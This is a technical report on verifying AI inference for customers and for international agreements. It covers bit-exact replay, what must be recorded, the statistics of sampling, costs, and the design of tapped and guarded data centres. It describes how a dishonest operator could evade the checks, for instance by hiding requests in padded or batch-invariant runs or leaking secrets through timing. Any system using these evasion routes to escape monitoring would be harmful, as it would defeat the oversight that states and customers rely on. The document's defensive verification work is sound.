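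The gaps at B are harder to close because these conditions change with the traffic. One condition is how the engine splits long prompts. Suppose a server processes at most 512 tokens per pass and is generating replies for 12 users, one token each. It has room for 500 tokens of a new prompt, so it reads a 1,000-token prompt in two chunks of 500. With 112 users, it has room for 400 and reads the same prompt in chunks of 400, 400 and 200. Tests in *Vosti* showed that the split often changes the logits. Cankaya's footnote covers the split if the recorded lengths include the number of tokens each request contributes to each pass.

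Prefix caching is a more serious problem because the stored keys and values contain the rounding errors of the run that produced them. Suppose request A fills the cache while sharing a batch with 30 others, and request B reuses the result an hour later. To reproduce B exactly, the verifier has to recompute the shared prefix under A's conditions, and A may have reused results from an even earlier request. *Inference for Reasoning Models* therefore includes in its list the state of the cache, its history of reuse and the order of requests. An operator could shorten this chain of dependencies by always computing shared prefixes under fixed conditions, or by turning the cache off, which would make inference somewhat slower.

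The boundary between prefill and decode can also move. Normally it falls at the end of the prompt, so a verifier can locate it from the tokens. But a server that runs out of memory may delete the stored keys and values of an unfinished reply and recompute them later in one prefill. This doesn't change the text already generated, but it may change the later logits, so the prover would have to record each time it happens.

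A record of batch sizes would miss two effects. The lengths of other requests can matter, as in the Gemma 3 tests, where one long request changed how the attention code divided the work for shorter ones. *Vosti* reports a related effect in SGLang, where some decode runs used a wider table for locating stored keys, and the width could change the choice of kernel even though the keys were the same.

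Speculative decoding adds rows to the matrices. If a small model proposes four tokens for each request, the large model processes five positions per request instead of one. The prover has to record how many tokens were proposed and accepted at each step, and also report the small model's weights. A rounding difference can change which proposals the large model accepts, and therefore the shape of later passes.

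Expert routing usually doesn't need to be logged separately. In a mixture-of-experts model, the router selects experts based on the activations, so a verifier who reproduces the activations also reproduces the routing. Cankaya repeated runs of three such models exactly without recording which experts they used. The exception is when an engine limits how many tokens an expert can take, because the verifier then also needs the other requests' tokens. The record should also list which GPU holds which experts and track any changes the operator makes to this placement while serving.

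Cankaya's alternative to logging batch sizes is to record whole batches, which supplies the text, lengths and positions of the other requests in the batch. Adding the engine's scheduling decisions would fill most of the remaining gaps. For each pass, the prover would list the requests in order, with the numbers of new and cached tokens in each. With 100 requests per pass, 50 passes a second and eight bytes per request, this list would take about 3.5 GB a day, which is manageable but 400 times the size of the log of batch sizes.

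The five items are therefore enough for a simple server that processes each prompt whole, keeps prefill and decode separate and doesn't reuse prefixes, but not for many busy commercial servers. Cankaya's experiments used fixed sets of prompts rather than live traffic, so they were unlikely to expose most of these gaps.

A replay can fail to match even when the record is complete. Lim and Yong set up the same model ten times and, after each setup, ran it three times on the same input. They compared the second and third runs with the first, and the tokens differed in four of the 20 comparisons. They attribute this to the order of floating-point operations on the GPU but have not identified the kernel responsible. To deal with such cases, Qi and colleagues test each installation before relying on it and exclude components whose results don't repeat. Besides cuDNN's attention code, they exclude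 TF32, a mode that shortens 32-bit inputs to speed up multiplication. *Inference for Reasoning Models* has a much longer list of fields, which it describes as necessary but not sufficient. It says the fields are useful because they make known differences visible and failed replays easier to diagnose.

### False reports that a different GPU would miss

A verifier that has neither the prover's type of GPU nor an emulator of it can still re-run the work and look for unusually large differences. Whether this exposes a false report depends on which item the prover misreports. When Cankaya tested this across A100s and H100s, false reports of the quantization method or the attention code stood out clearly.

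A false batch size or degree of tensor parallelism did not. The total difference was about the same as the difference from changing the GPU alone, a ratio of about 1. Simple geometry suggests why. Two unrelated rounding errors combine like the sides of a right triangle, so if the false setting causes an error r times as large as the change of GPU, the ratio is roughly

√(1 + r²)

With r = 0.25, the ratio is only 1.03. Even a perfectly repeatable small error is hard to see next to a large one. The ratio can fall below 1, because the two errors can partly cancel.

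The decode result is more informative about batch size than the prefill result, because Cankaya used 10,000-token prompts in this test, and with prompts that long the batch size makes no difference in prefill even on the same GPU. Using the right GPU isn't enough to check the batch size of a decode run either. When Cankaya checked decode runs on an A100 by feeding the tokens through an A100 in prefill, a false batch size gave a ratio of 0.98. To check the batch size, a verifier has to repeat the decode steps.

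A prover could probably also misreport its GPU model without being caught. In Cankaya's comparison, hidden states from an H100 differed from those from an A100 by 0.526 and from those from an A40 by 0.549. A verifier with only an H100 would have trouble telling whether the prover had used an A100 or an A40.

A verifier with a different type of GPU from the provider's can therefore detect whether the provider has substituted cheaper weights, which is what matters most to customers. It can't check the reported batch size or number of GPUs, which matter most between states because false figures could conceal computing capacity.

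### Batch-invariant kernels and the batch size

If the prover uses batch-invariant kernels, it can leave the batch size out of the record. If the engine also produces the same bits however the prompt is split or the cache is used, as Vosti does, the prover can omit the entries that are hardest to log. This is clearly better for customers, who want the right answer regardless of how many other people are using the server.

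The drawback of batch-invariant kernels is that the activations no longer provide evidence of the batch size. If a prover declares 32 requests but runs 64 with ordinary kernels, a replay with 32 will usually produce different bits in decode, and the check will fail. Batch-invariant kernels produce the same bits in both cases, so the other 32 requests stay hidden. The verifier would have to detect them another way, such as by monitoring the server's network traffic.

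Engines that pad their batches, such as CoRun, have the same weakness. A dishonest prover could replace the dummy tokens with unreported requests, and the declared requests would still match.

The same trade-off applies to other conditions. Xin and colleagues describe a system called TBIK whose outputs match across different degrees of tensor parallelism. A verifier with fewer GPUs than the prover can therefore replay the inference more easily, but can no longer tell from a match how many GPUs the prover used.

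Cankaya suggests using this deliberately, through an agreement that requires the prover to run kernels whose results depend on the property the verifier cares about, so that a false report produces mismatched bits. Between states, this is a reason to keep ordinary kernels and a longer record. The evidence would still be incomplete, because neighbouring batch sizes sometimes give identical results and the batch size can't be detected from prefill when prompts are long. An engine could in principle be sensitive to batch size but not to prompt splitting or caching, which would keep the useful evidence and shorten the log, but someone would have to design kernels to do this.

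### Full activations, hashes and projections

The prover also has to save something for the verifier to compare with the replay. Saving all the activations would give the verifier the most information, but Cankaya considers it infeasible. The last layer of Llama 3.1 8B produces 8,192 bytes per token. OpenRouter's averages for late 2025 were about 5,400 tokens per prompt and 600 per reply, so a request of that size would take 49 MB for that layer and about 1.6 GB for the outputs of all 32 layers.

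Cankaya proposes saving a hash of one late activation list instead, such as the last layer's hidden state at the final token of a long sequence. A common type of hash takes 32 bytes, whatever the length of the text. The final token is a good choice because attention makes its activations depend on every earlier token in every layer, so an error almost anywhere in the computation can change them. The exceptions are a few operations such as the last layer's feed-forward step for an earlier token, which affects only that token's logits. The verifier can cover these by checking that the replay also produces the same tokens.

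A hash allows no tolerance because it doesn't preserve distance. In BF16, the next number after 1 is 1.0078125. If one activation out of 4,096 changes from 1 to 1.0078125, the new hash looks unrelated to the old one, just as it would if the activation had changed to 1,000. The verifier learns only that something differs, so a hash is useless to anyone who re-runs the model on another type of GPU without an emulator.

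A projection keeps some information about distance. In a simplified example with three activations, let a = (3, 1, −2) on the prover's machine and â = (3, 1.01, −2) on the verifier's. With the single row P = (1, −1, 1), the projections are

Pa = 3 − 1 − 2 = 0

Pâ = 3 − 1.01 − 2 = −0.01

A small change in the activations produces a small change in the projection, and the verifier can decide whether to accept it. Karvonen and colleagues use random projections of this kind in Activation-DiFR. They say fingerprinting schemes typically need 5 to 20 bytes per token. A single 32-byte hash for a 600-token reply is about 0.05 bytes per token, but it covers only one position and doesn't show where an error began.

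Projections are less strict than hashes. In the example, raising the first two activations by the same amount leaves the result at 0. With 32 random rows and thousands of activations, an accidental change is very unlikely to cancel out this way, but many lists still share the same projection. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* suggests that the verifier supply fresh random values for the projection while the server is running, so that the prover can't prepare the evidence in advance.

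Exact replay needs only a hash, while a statistical test needs a projection or the tokens themselves. A prover could save both a hash and a projection with little overhead, so that the hash determines whether the run passes and the projection helps to investigate a failure. Hashes from several layers would also show where the original run and the replay first differed.

The timing of the report matters as much as its contents. In the system overview's design, devices on the network cables send the verifier hashes of the server's traffic as it passes. The prover keeps the underlying data and writes a manifest, a list of claims about what the servers were doing. The verifier picks the samples to check afterwards. If the prover can't supply data that match an earlier hash, the prover fails outright. If the data match but the replay doesn't, the two sides investigate.

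### What providers disclose today

Commercial services disclose far less than this. OpenAI documents that a response can include a field called system_fingerprint, a code for the combination of weights, infrastructure and other settings that produced it. The code changes when OpenAI updates the numerical configuration of its servers or when the customer changes the request settings. A customer can use it to notice that something changed, but can't tell from it which GPU, kernels or weights were used.

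Microsoft, which offers a similar feature, warns that responses can still vary when the seed and fingerprint are the same. This would be expected if the fingerprint covers the fixed items but not the batch size. Users also report in *Lack of determinisim even with temp 0 and fixed seed*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that the fingerprint field came back empty. The software developer Vincent Schmalbach notes that support varies between providers.

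EigenAI's signed requests and receipts come much closer to a usable record. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng et al., 2026) describes a more general format, designed to let customers check their bills. The provider registers each installation once, with hashes of the model, the tokenizer and the serving rules. For each call, it signs a receipt with commitments to the result, the number of tokens processed and reused, and a link to the cache state left by an earlier call.

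In tests with five models, signing these receipts kept throughput at 94% to 107% of normal and added 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing outside the model per request. The format was not designed for exact replay and has no field for the batch size. But it shows that a provider can report fixed items once and changing items with each call without slowing the service much, and can use commitments to keep the contents private.

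### What the law requires

The closest legal requirement is in the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. Article 12, as quoted by the software company AgenticRail, requires high-risk systems to allow the "automatic recording of events (logs)". The logs should make it possible to reconstruct what happened and identify risks. A record of what the system received and did is enough for that, so the logs don't need to include the order in which a GPU added its numbers.

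This duty doesn't apply yet. The law firm Kennedys, in *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, lists record-keeping among the obligations the European Commission proposed to delay. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the final amendment is in force and that obligations for many high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The delay does not cover oversight of general-purpose models, according to ComplexDiscovery.

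The EU AI Act does not appear to require a record of the GPU model, kernels or batch sizes used to produce an output, either in the provisions now in force or in those that have been delayed. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, US state laws and Chinese rules would each need a separate check.

The law routinely requires detailed technical logs in some other fields. The system overview cites MiFID II, the EU's rules for financial markets, which require timestamped records for audits. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, used 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy and timestamp its network traffic. The strictest level of a US government memorandum required federal civilian agencies to keep complete copies of network traffic for 72 hours, until a more flexible rule replaced it in May 2026. A government that wanted records of AI inference could follow these precedents, but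 it would have to specify the numerical details itself.

### What the record reveals about the prover

A company may resist such a rule because the record can show how its service is used. Cankaya argues that a prover would give away almost no trade secrets. That is fair for the GPU model and standard software, but less so for a log of batch sizes, which shows how busy each server is from moment to moment. Cache records could also reveal which requests begin with the same text.

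The system overview addresses this by splitting the manifest into an optional public version and a private one. The public version contains only broad labels, such as which hashes belong to a reply and which to a file download. The private version, which contains the tokens and projected activations, stays in the prover's facility. Isolated computers there, trusted separately by each side, re-run the sample and normally release only the result. If one of them passes the work to an untrusted GPU, it withholds the prover's claimed answer so that the GPU can't copy it.

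An ordinary customer has no such facility and would have to rely on commitments or on what the vendor is willing to publish. The table applies to ordinary kernels. "Exact replay" means re-running the work on the same type of GPU or with a complete emulator.

| Item | Fixed or changing | Who can confirm it | What it reveals about the business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU model | Fixed for each server | An inspector on site, or a verifier with exact replay, though related models can match | The type and age of the hardware |
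| Exact weights | Fixed until the next model update | A verifier who has a copy | The model itself, or only the timing of updates if the prover gives a hash |
| Division among GPUs | Fixed until the operator rearranges the servers | A verifier with exact replay, except for layers divided into groups | The hardware needed to serve the model, and so its likely cost |
| Software, custom kernels and settings | Fixed until the next update | A verifier who runs the same package | Any private methods for running the model faster |
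| Batch size | Changes at each forward pass | A verifier with exact replay, but only in part | Demand and spare capacity |
| Prompt splitting and cache use | Changes with each request and pass | A verifier with exact replay and the earlier requests | Traffic patterns and shared prompts |
| Speculative decoding steps | Change at each forward pass | A verifier who also has the small model | The method of speeding up replies and how well it works |
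| Prompt and reply | Change with each request | The customer, for text the customer can see | Users' conversations and hidden instructions |
| Sampling settings and seed | Can change with each request | The customer who set them, or a verifier who repeats the sampling | Little, apart from the vendor's default settings |

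## How much must be re-computed, and what it costs

Replaying all of a prover's work would take about as much computing as the original work did, so a verifier checks a random sample. The sample can be small because the size needed depends on how common false records are and hardly at all on how much work the prover does.

### The chance of finding a false record

Suppose that a share p of the prover's records is false. A record picked at random is honest with probability 1 − p, and k independent picks are all honest with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of finding at least one false record is therefore

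P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If 0.1% of the records are false and the verifier checks 3,200 of them, 0.999^3,200 is about 0.04, so P is about 96%.

The total number of records, N, doesn't appear in the formula. In practice, a verifier would not pick the same record twice, and N then has a slight effect. If F records are false, the exact chance of missing them all is

(1 − F/N) · (1 − F/(N − 1)) · … · (1 − F/(N − k + 1))

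When N is much larger than k, every factor is almost equal to 1 − F/N, which is 1 − p. The next table shows the result for 3,200 samples. The last row is roughly a day's traffic on OpenRouter, based on the 2 × 10¹² tokens a day that Cankaya cites and 6,000 tokens per request.

| Records | False records | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 97.9% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 96.1% |
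| 333 million | 333,000 | 95.9% |

To have a 95% chance of catching at least one false record, the verifier needs to re-compute a random sample of about 3/p records, where p is the fraction that are false. That is about 3,000 records if 0.1% are false and 30,000 if 0.01% are.

The formula assumes that a replay exposes every false record in the sample. Some may pass, because a false batch size, for example, sometimes leaves the bits unchanged. If a replay exposes a false record only with probability d, p becomes p · d. With d = 0.5, 3,200 samples would give an 80% chance of detection instead of 96%, and the verifier would need twice as many samples to get back to 96%.

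### Cankaya's computing budget

A model performs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each active parameter and token. With A active parameters, B batches, S sequences per batch and T tokens per sequence, the verifier's work is

operations = 2 · A · B · S · T

Cankaya's base case is 50 batches of 64 sequences, each 6,000 tokens long, run on a mixture-of-experts model with 100 billion active parameters. Re-computing these 3,200 sequences takes about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 44 trillion per second if the verifier spreads the work over a day. The AMD EPYC 9965, a server processor with 192 cores, has a peak speed of about 27 trillion operations per second. Cankaya assumes that it sustains 60% of this, so the base case needs 2.7 processors, which rounds up to three.

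For the heaviest case, 500 batches of 100,000-token sequences, the paper estimates about 275 processors. Including the 60% factor, which that estimate omits, raises the number to about 457. The table applies the factor throughout. Cankaya adds that both estimates probably need to be multiplied by at least ten, because an emulator has to reproduce the GPU's order of addition.

| Batches | Tokens per sequence | Operations | Processors | With tenfold allowance |
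|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6,000 | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ | 3 | 27 |
| 50 | 30,000 | 1.9 × 10¹⁹ | 14 | 137 |
| 50 | 100,000 | 6.4 × 10¹⁹ | 46 | 457 |
| 500 | 6,000 | 3.8 × 10¹⁹ | 27 | 274 |
| 500 | 30,000 | 1.9 × 10²⁰ | 137 | 1,372 |
| 500 | 100,000 | 6.4 × 10²⁰ | 457 | 4,572 |

The paper concludes that "tens to hundreds of CPUs" are enough. That holds for four of the six rows, but the last two need thousands.

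The figures for long sequences are also too low, because the formula leaves out the multiplications inside attention. Cankaya estimates that these take as much arithmetic as the feed-forward blocks when the context is about three times the model's width (the length of its activation list), or about 25,000 tokens for a width of 8,192. In a 100,000-token sequence, the average token attends to about 50,000 earlier ones, so attention would take about twice as much arithmetic as the feed-forward blocks and would more than double the total. Models with sparse or linear attention would need less.

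The tenfold allowance is a guess, and the one published speed measurement suggests it is optimistic. Badash and colleagues' timings imply that their simulator multiplies matrices at about 2.7 billion operations per second. Cankaya's allowance implies 1.6 trillion per second on an EPYC, 600 times as fast. If the simulator used only one core, 192 similar cores would reach about a third of that speed. If it used the whole chip, the gap would be much wider. A better emulator could close some of the gap, since Badash and colleagues call their speed a baseline and leave optimization for later, but the tenfold allowance is best treated as a lower limit.

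A verifier with the prover's type of GPU avoids this problem. The arithmetic in the base case would take about two GPU-hours at the rate Gond and colleagues measured for cuBLAS on an H100. The real time would be longer, because decode rereads the weights from memory for every token and leaves most of the GPU's arithmetic circuits idle. The verifier may also have to compute tokens that the prover skipped. In a chat test by Xin and colleagues, about 64% of prompt tokens repeated the previous turn, and the prover could take most of those from its cache. A verifier who samples one turn has to compute them from scratch.

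The re-computation is small compared with the work being audited. Serving OpenRouter's traffic with a model of 100 billion active parameters would take about 4 × 10²³ operations a day. The base case is about 0.001% of that and the heaviest case about 0.16%. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* sets a target that the whole monitoring system should cost less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. Re-running a sample would easily fit within that target for a large prover. A smaller prover needs the same number of samples, so they make up a larger share of its traffic. For a prover that handles 333,000 requests a day, 3,200 samples are about 1%.

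### False records in the same batch

The calculation of a 96% chance treats the 3,200 sequences as independent samples, but the verifier in Cankaya's example picks 50 batches and checks everything in them. If false records occur together, the 64 sequences in a batch provide little more evidence than one. Suppose that one batch in 1,000 is entirely false and the rest are honest. The share of false records is still 0.1%, but the chance of picking a false batch is only

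1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

Even checking 500 batches would give only a 39% chance of finding a false record, but Cankaya's formula treats those batches as 32,000 independent samples and puts the chance of finding none at about 1 in 10¹⁴. The next table shows how the chance of detection depends on how the false records are distributed. They make up 0.1% of all records in every row.

| False sequences per affected batch of 64 | Batches affected | Chance with 50 whole batches | Chance with 3,200 sequences from different batches |
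|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4% | 96% | 96% |
| 8 | 0.8% | 33% | 96% |
| 32 | 0.2% | 10% | 96% |
| 64 | 0.1% | 5% | 96% |

A verifier should expect the kinds of cheating that matter most between states to make whole batches false. A prover who hides extra requests in a batch misreports the batch size for every declared request in it, and a server running the wrong weights makes all of its batches false.

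The difference also affects deterrence. The system overview requires the expected penalty to exceed the gain from cheating. At a 96% chance of detection, the penalty only has to be slightly larger than the gain, but at 5% it has to be about 20 times as large. If the prover keeps cheating, checking 50 whole batches every day would raise the chance of detection to 95% after about 60 days.

Drawing each sequence from a different batch solves the problem if the verifier doesn't need the other requests' tokens. In Cankaya's experiments, those tokens never changed the result, so the recorded batch sizes would be enough. An emulator can compute the sampled sequence alone, adding numbers in the order used for the full batch, which keeps the total at 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations.

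On a real GPU, the verifier has to fill the other 63 places in the batch to get the same matrix shapes. Dummy tokens would work, but the GPU could then perform up to 64 times as much arithmetic, about 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations. The verifier could instead fill them with other sampled sequences, but only if their batch sizes had been the same at every step, which will be rare under continuous batching. With a batch-invariant engine, the verifier can batch any sampled sequences together.

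If one request's tokens can affect another's result, as in 8-bit formats that use one scale for the whole batch, the verifier has to replay 3,200 whole batches. At 6,000 tokens per sequence, that would take about 176 processors, or at least 1,760 with the allowance for emulation.

### What the prover pays

The verifier's work grows with the size of the sample, but most of the prover's overhead grows with its total traffic. With ordinary kernels, that overhead is mainly storage. At OpenRouter's volume, a 32-byte hash for each request takes about 11 GB a day. The prompts and replies take about 8 TB a day at four bytes per token, and the prover has to keep them for as long as the verifier may ask for them.

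In the design described in the system overview, the prover can also regenerate its network traffic on demand instead of storing it. Regenerating it requires custom networking software, because an ordinary operating system divides the same data into packets differently each time.

The prover also has to keep old weights and software. A 400-billion-parameter model stored in 16 bits takes about 800 GB, which is little compared with months of traffic. Keeping old GPUs may be harder, since someone needs a working machine of each type, or an emulator for it, until the audit period ends.

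Lost throughput can cost far more than storage. One percent of 4 × 10²³ operations a day is about 1,000 times the verifier's work in the base case. A method that makes checking easier can therefore raise the total cost if it slows the server even slightly.

Xin and colleagues measured this loss for Detent as it generated replies with fixed seeds. Throughput was 8% below that of the standard engine for Llama-3.1-8B, 13% below for Llama-3.1-70B and 16% below for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The losses reported for other systems are smaller. Alves and colleagues say that EigenAI's deterministic kernels reach 95–98% of cuBLAS's throughput on Hopper GPUs, and DeepSeek claims minimal overhead for its batch-invariant kernels in its V4 report, which Cankaya cites. An operator who wants such an engine anyway, for example to keep training stable, has already accepted the loss.

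### Comparing the four approaches

The table shows how much work each approach requires from the prover and from the verifier. The figures come from different models and tests, so they show only the rough scale.

| Approach | Cost to the prover | Cost to the verifier | Measured on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording conditions (Cankaya) | One integer per forward pass and one hash per sequence, with no change of kernels | A replay on the same type of GPU, or an emulator that is at least ten times slower than ordinary arithmetic | Estimates; the exactness tests used Qwen, Mistral and other models |
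| Batch-invariant engine (Xin and colleagues) | 8–16% less throughput with fixed seeds | A replay on the same type of GPU, in any batch | Llama-3.1-8B and 70B, Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Statistical test (Karvonen and colleagues) | Nothing for tokens and seeds, or up to 7.25 bytes per token for activation fingerprints | One prefill, often 3–5 times as fast as decode | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Cryptographic proof (Solberg) | 50 times the computation, or 6.4 cents, for each proved request of 4,096 tokens | 19 seconds on one CPU core, without the weights | Qwen2.5-32B |

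Attestation has no row because its computing cost is small. Its main costs are guarding and inspecting the chips.

The statistical test takes the least compute to run, but the table leaves out the work of investigating each false alarm. At the 1% limit on false alarms that Karvonen and colleagues use, a verifier who tested 3,200 replies separately could get up to 32 false alarms, while the sample would contain only about three false replies. Replaying the flagged replies exactly would settle most of the alarms with little compute, but it would not catch false replies that the statistical test had missed. If the provider doesn't share its seeds, the verifier can use cross-entropy instead, but needs about 5 to 10 times as many samples to detect faults such as quantization.

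A verifier can request proofs for only a sample of replies, since proving every reply looks extremely expensive. The system overview proposes this if zero-knowledge proofs become practical. At Solberg's measured rates, proofs for 3,200 requests of 4,096 tokens would take 82 GPU-hours and cost about $205. They would occupy about 420 GiB, and checking them would take 17 hours on one CPU core. The proofs are affordable for an audit of this size. The larger burden is that the prover has to serve the slower and slightly less accurate integer model to all its users, because it can't know which requests the verifier will choose.

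Hiding the weights adds other constraints. According to Solberg, a single FlashProve commitment to the weights can serve at most 688,127 batches of proofs. With 24 requests per batch, that would last about 14 years at 3,200 requests a day, but little more than an hour if the prover proved all of OpenRouter's traffic. Song's design has no such limit, but the prover has to store 32 to 64 bytes of encoded data per parameter. For a model with 100 billion parameters, that is 3.2 to 6.4 TB, compared with 0.2 TB for the 16-bit weights.

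Proving only part of each run can still be slow. In Lim and Yong's Llama-2-70B test, committing to the run and proving five chunks took 21 minutes, but the prover first spent 13.5 hours generating the integer trace on its CPU server. Preparing the model had taken another 5.4 hours, which the prover has to do only once.

EigenAI keeps the average cost low by re-running a request only when someone asks. Besides formal challenges, Alves and colleagues describe "light audits", in which a few randomly chosen verifiers repeat a request but cannot impose a penalty. The company could pay for these out of usage fees. A formal challenge costs more because every committee member has to repeat the inference.

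### A single false record

Total traffic drops out of the detection formula only because p is a share. If the number of false records stays the same while traffic grows, p shrinks and the verifier needs more samples. For F false records, the chance of finding at least one is roughly

P ≈ 1 − e^(−kF/N)

With 3,200 samples from 333 million requests a day, the results are:

| False requests per day | Chance of detection that day |
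|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001%, or about 1 in 104,000 |
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 72,000 | 50% |
| 333,000 | 96% |

A prover who falsified 1,000 requests every day would have a 97% chance of being caught within a year, but one who did so on only one day would probably escape. Taking ten times as many samples would raise the chance of finding a single false record only to about 1 in 10,400. The verifier would have to re-run half of all traffic to have a 50% chance of finding it.

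The system overview argues that random sampling suits covert adversaries because it has to catch them only once. That works against a prover who needs to cheat often, for instance to train a model in secret or run large amounts of unreported inference. It works less well against the violation the overview describes as hardest to detect, using an approved model for a forbidden purpose. This may take only a few conversations, and the verifier has to sample one of them before it can examine the text.

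Labels in the prover's manifest could let the verifier concentrate on certain kinds of record. If they narrowed the search to 10,000 records, 3,200 samples would have a 32% chance of including a particular record. But a dishonest prover also writes the labels, and could put the false record in a category the verifier rarely checks. The alternative is to check every record, using a proof for each request or attestation.

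## What a bit-exact match proves and what it leaves unchecked

Checking a random sample can expose false entries only among the records the prover hands over. If the prover leaves a computation out of the records, or runs it in a building the verifier doesn't know about, every replay can match even though the prover is breaking the agreement. A verifier has to establish four separate claims, and a bit-exact match supports only the one in the top row.

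| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The reported computation gives the reported output | A bit-exact replay |
| The record dates from the time of the run | A commitment that reached the verifier before it chose what to check |
| The prover reported all the work on the monitored machines | Measurements of the machines' traffic, memory and power use |
| The prover has no unreported machines | Tracking of chips, inspections and intelligence |

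In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the problem in much the same way, but they also ask whether the declared computation followed the rules. A replay can't show this, because a server that runs an approved model exactly as declared will pass every numerical check even if someone is using the model to commit fraud.

An accurate record is both faithful and unique. It is faithful if re-running the declared program gives the declared results, and unique if the prover could not practically have produced it without running that program at the claimed time. A bit-exact match shows that the record is faithful, but not that it is unique. A prover could invent a prompt later, run the model on it and write a record that replays perfectly, so the verifier needs separate evidence of when the run took place.

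### One request, from the cable to the verdict

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes how the evidence could fit together in an agreement between rival states. The prover's servers sit in pods of perhaps a few hundred GPUs, and each pod can communicate with the outside only over monitored cables. Suppose a customer sends a question to a model in one of these pods:

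1. The question arrives over the cable and the reply leaves the same way. A network tap, a device that copies passing traffic, picks up both along with everything else on the line.
2. The tap hashes the traffic in groups of packets. Nobody can reprogram it, and it has no information about where one message ends and the next begins. Only the hashes leave the building.
3. The prover and the verifier both receive the hashes and note when they arrived. The prover also computes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure the tap sent nothing else.
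4. The prover stores the traffic and writes the manifest, which links ranges of hashes to particular requests.
5. At some later date, the verifier picks hashes at random and sends its choice over a one-way link to a sealed group of computers inside the prover's facility.
6. The prover gives these computers the stored traffic, the manifest entries and the conditions of the run.
7. At least three computers do the checking. The prover trusts one, the verifier another and a third party the third. Each compares the data with the hashes, reassembles the question and the reply, and re-runs the model.
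8. The computers screen the exchange for violations and compare their verdicts. If they agree, they release a short result. For a clean record, it can consist of nothing but the hashes that the verifier picked.

If the three computers disagree, no result leaves the facility and the two sides investigate why.

The hash fixes the traffic before the prover knows which requests the verifier will choose, but the tap copies tokens, not activations. Suppose a server ran 64 requests together and the prover claims it ran 32. The tokens will usually be the same either way. If the prover computes its activation hash only after the challenge, it can rerun the request in a batch of 32 and report the hash from that run. To prevent this, the prover has to send the activation hash over the tapped cable during the original run.

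A hash shows only that the data existed by a certain time. To show that the prover didn't compute the data much earlier, Baker and colleagues suggest making the output depend on a value the verifier supplies, for example through the sampling seed. The run must then have happened after the verifier sent the value and before it received the hash.

### Protecting the weights and customers' data

The verifier's staff outside the facility never receive weights, prompts or replies, even in encrypted form. The verifier's equipment inside the facility poses a greater risk, because the replay computers handle all three. In Cankaya's design, both sides therefore receive a copy of every outgoing signal. A pair of fused glass fibres with no electronics makes the copy, and either side can examine the fibres under a microscope.

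Even a correct message could carry hidden information in its timing or in the shape of its light pulses. The prover's equipment therefore converts each signal from light to electricity and back, and sends it on in batches or after a random delay. A second splitter returns a copy to the verifier's device, which can confirm that the prover didn't change the message.

A rigged computer could still leak a little information by giving a wrong verdict, which would make the comparison fail and produce no result. Someone waiting outside would learn one bit from the missing result. The two sides would have to agree on how many such faults to tolerate. Even a few leaked bits could matter, but the replay computers may fill only three racks, which would make them easier to guard than a whole data centre.

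*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting the checking computers in a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together. A single shared site has fewer places where secrets could leak than a group of computers in every facility, but the prover has to send its secrets there. In Cankaya's design, they stay in the prover's own building.

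### What the design assumes about physical security

Neither side has to trust a chip that its rival could have made or altered. According to the system overview, researchers have sabotaged chips by changing only the impurities in the silicon. Such changes add no circuits and are nearly impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope. Security therefore depends on guarding the equipment and checking one computer against another.

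Guards, cameras and sensors would have to monitor these things all the time:

- who enters the data centre and which devices they touch
- the cabling of the taps and sensors
- radio and acoustic signals from the servers
- the perimeter of the facility

Inspectors would check random samples of the optical parts, the sensors and any seals. These conditions are demanding because a tap cannot detect signals that bypass it. Cankaya considers it much more realistic to keep such leaks below kilobits per second than to eliminate them. At one kilobit per second, copying 200 GB of weights would take about 50 years. But the same leak could carry nearly 60 tokens a second at 17 bits per token. That is enough for a few secret conversations, though far less than a pod can generate.

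The design is a working draft. It does not cover how to install the equipment securely, and some parts don't exist yet, including a hard-wired device that would remove hidden signals from network traffic.

### Changes that leave the numbers untouched

A match shows that the reported conditions produce the recorded activations. Other conditions may produce them too. In the notation used earlier, where a = g(W, x, c), the true conditions could be anything in the set

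{c : g(W, x, c) = a}

Pipeline parallelism doesn't change the results, so a replay can't show how many GPUs the prover used for it. Neighbouring batch sizes or a related GPU model may also produce the same bits, as may any batch size with a batch-invariant engine. Cankaya therefore limits the claim to "numerically relevant" changes.

Rounding errors also contain no information about time. A GPU that finishes a request in half the expected time produces the same bits as a slower one, so a match doesn't show what the GPU did with the time left over, or whether a separate program shared the GPU without changing the declared computation.

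### Accounting for all the work on a monitored machine

The main safeguard in the reference design is that everything leaving a pod should follow from what went in. If the checking computers can reproduce every reply exactly, an unreported result can only leave as unexplained traffic or by a route that bypasses the tap. This makes it hard to get unreported results out of the pod, but doesn't show that no extra work took place inside.

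Baker and colleagues propose checking whether the declared work accounts for the time the chips were running:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilization)

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that a workload achieves. Suppose 1,000 chips run for an hour, each can perform at most 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations in that hour, and the prover declares 1.2 × 10²¹ operations in total. The declared work accounts for all 1,000 chip-hours at 33.3% utilization, but only 833 at 40%, which leaves 167 unaccounted for.

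The result therefore depends heavily on utilization, which the verifier has to estimate and which ranges from below 1% to about 90% depending on the workload, hardware and software. Power meters and other sensors can narrow the estimate, though the relation between power and operations is complicated. If exact replay confirms the batch size, the kernels and how the work was split among GPUs, the verifier can also estimate more closely how fast the chips should have run. Batch-invariant kernels would remove some of that evidence.

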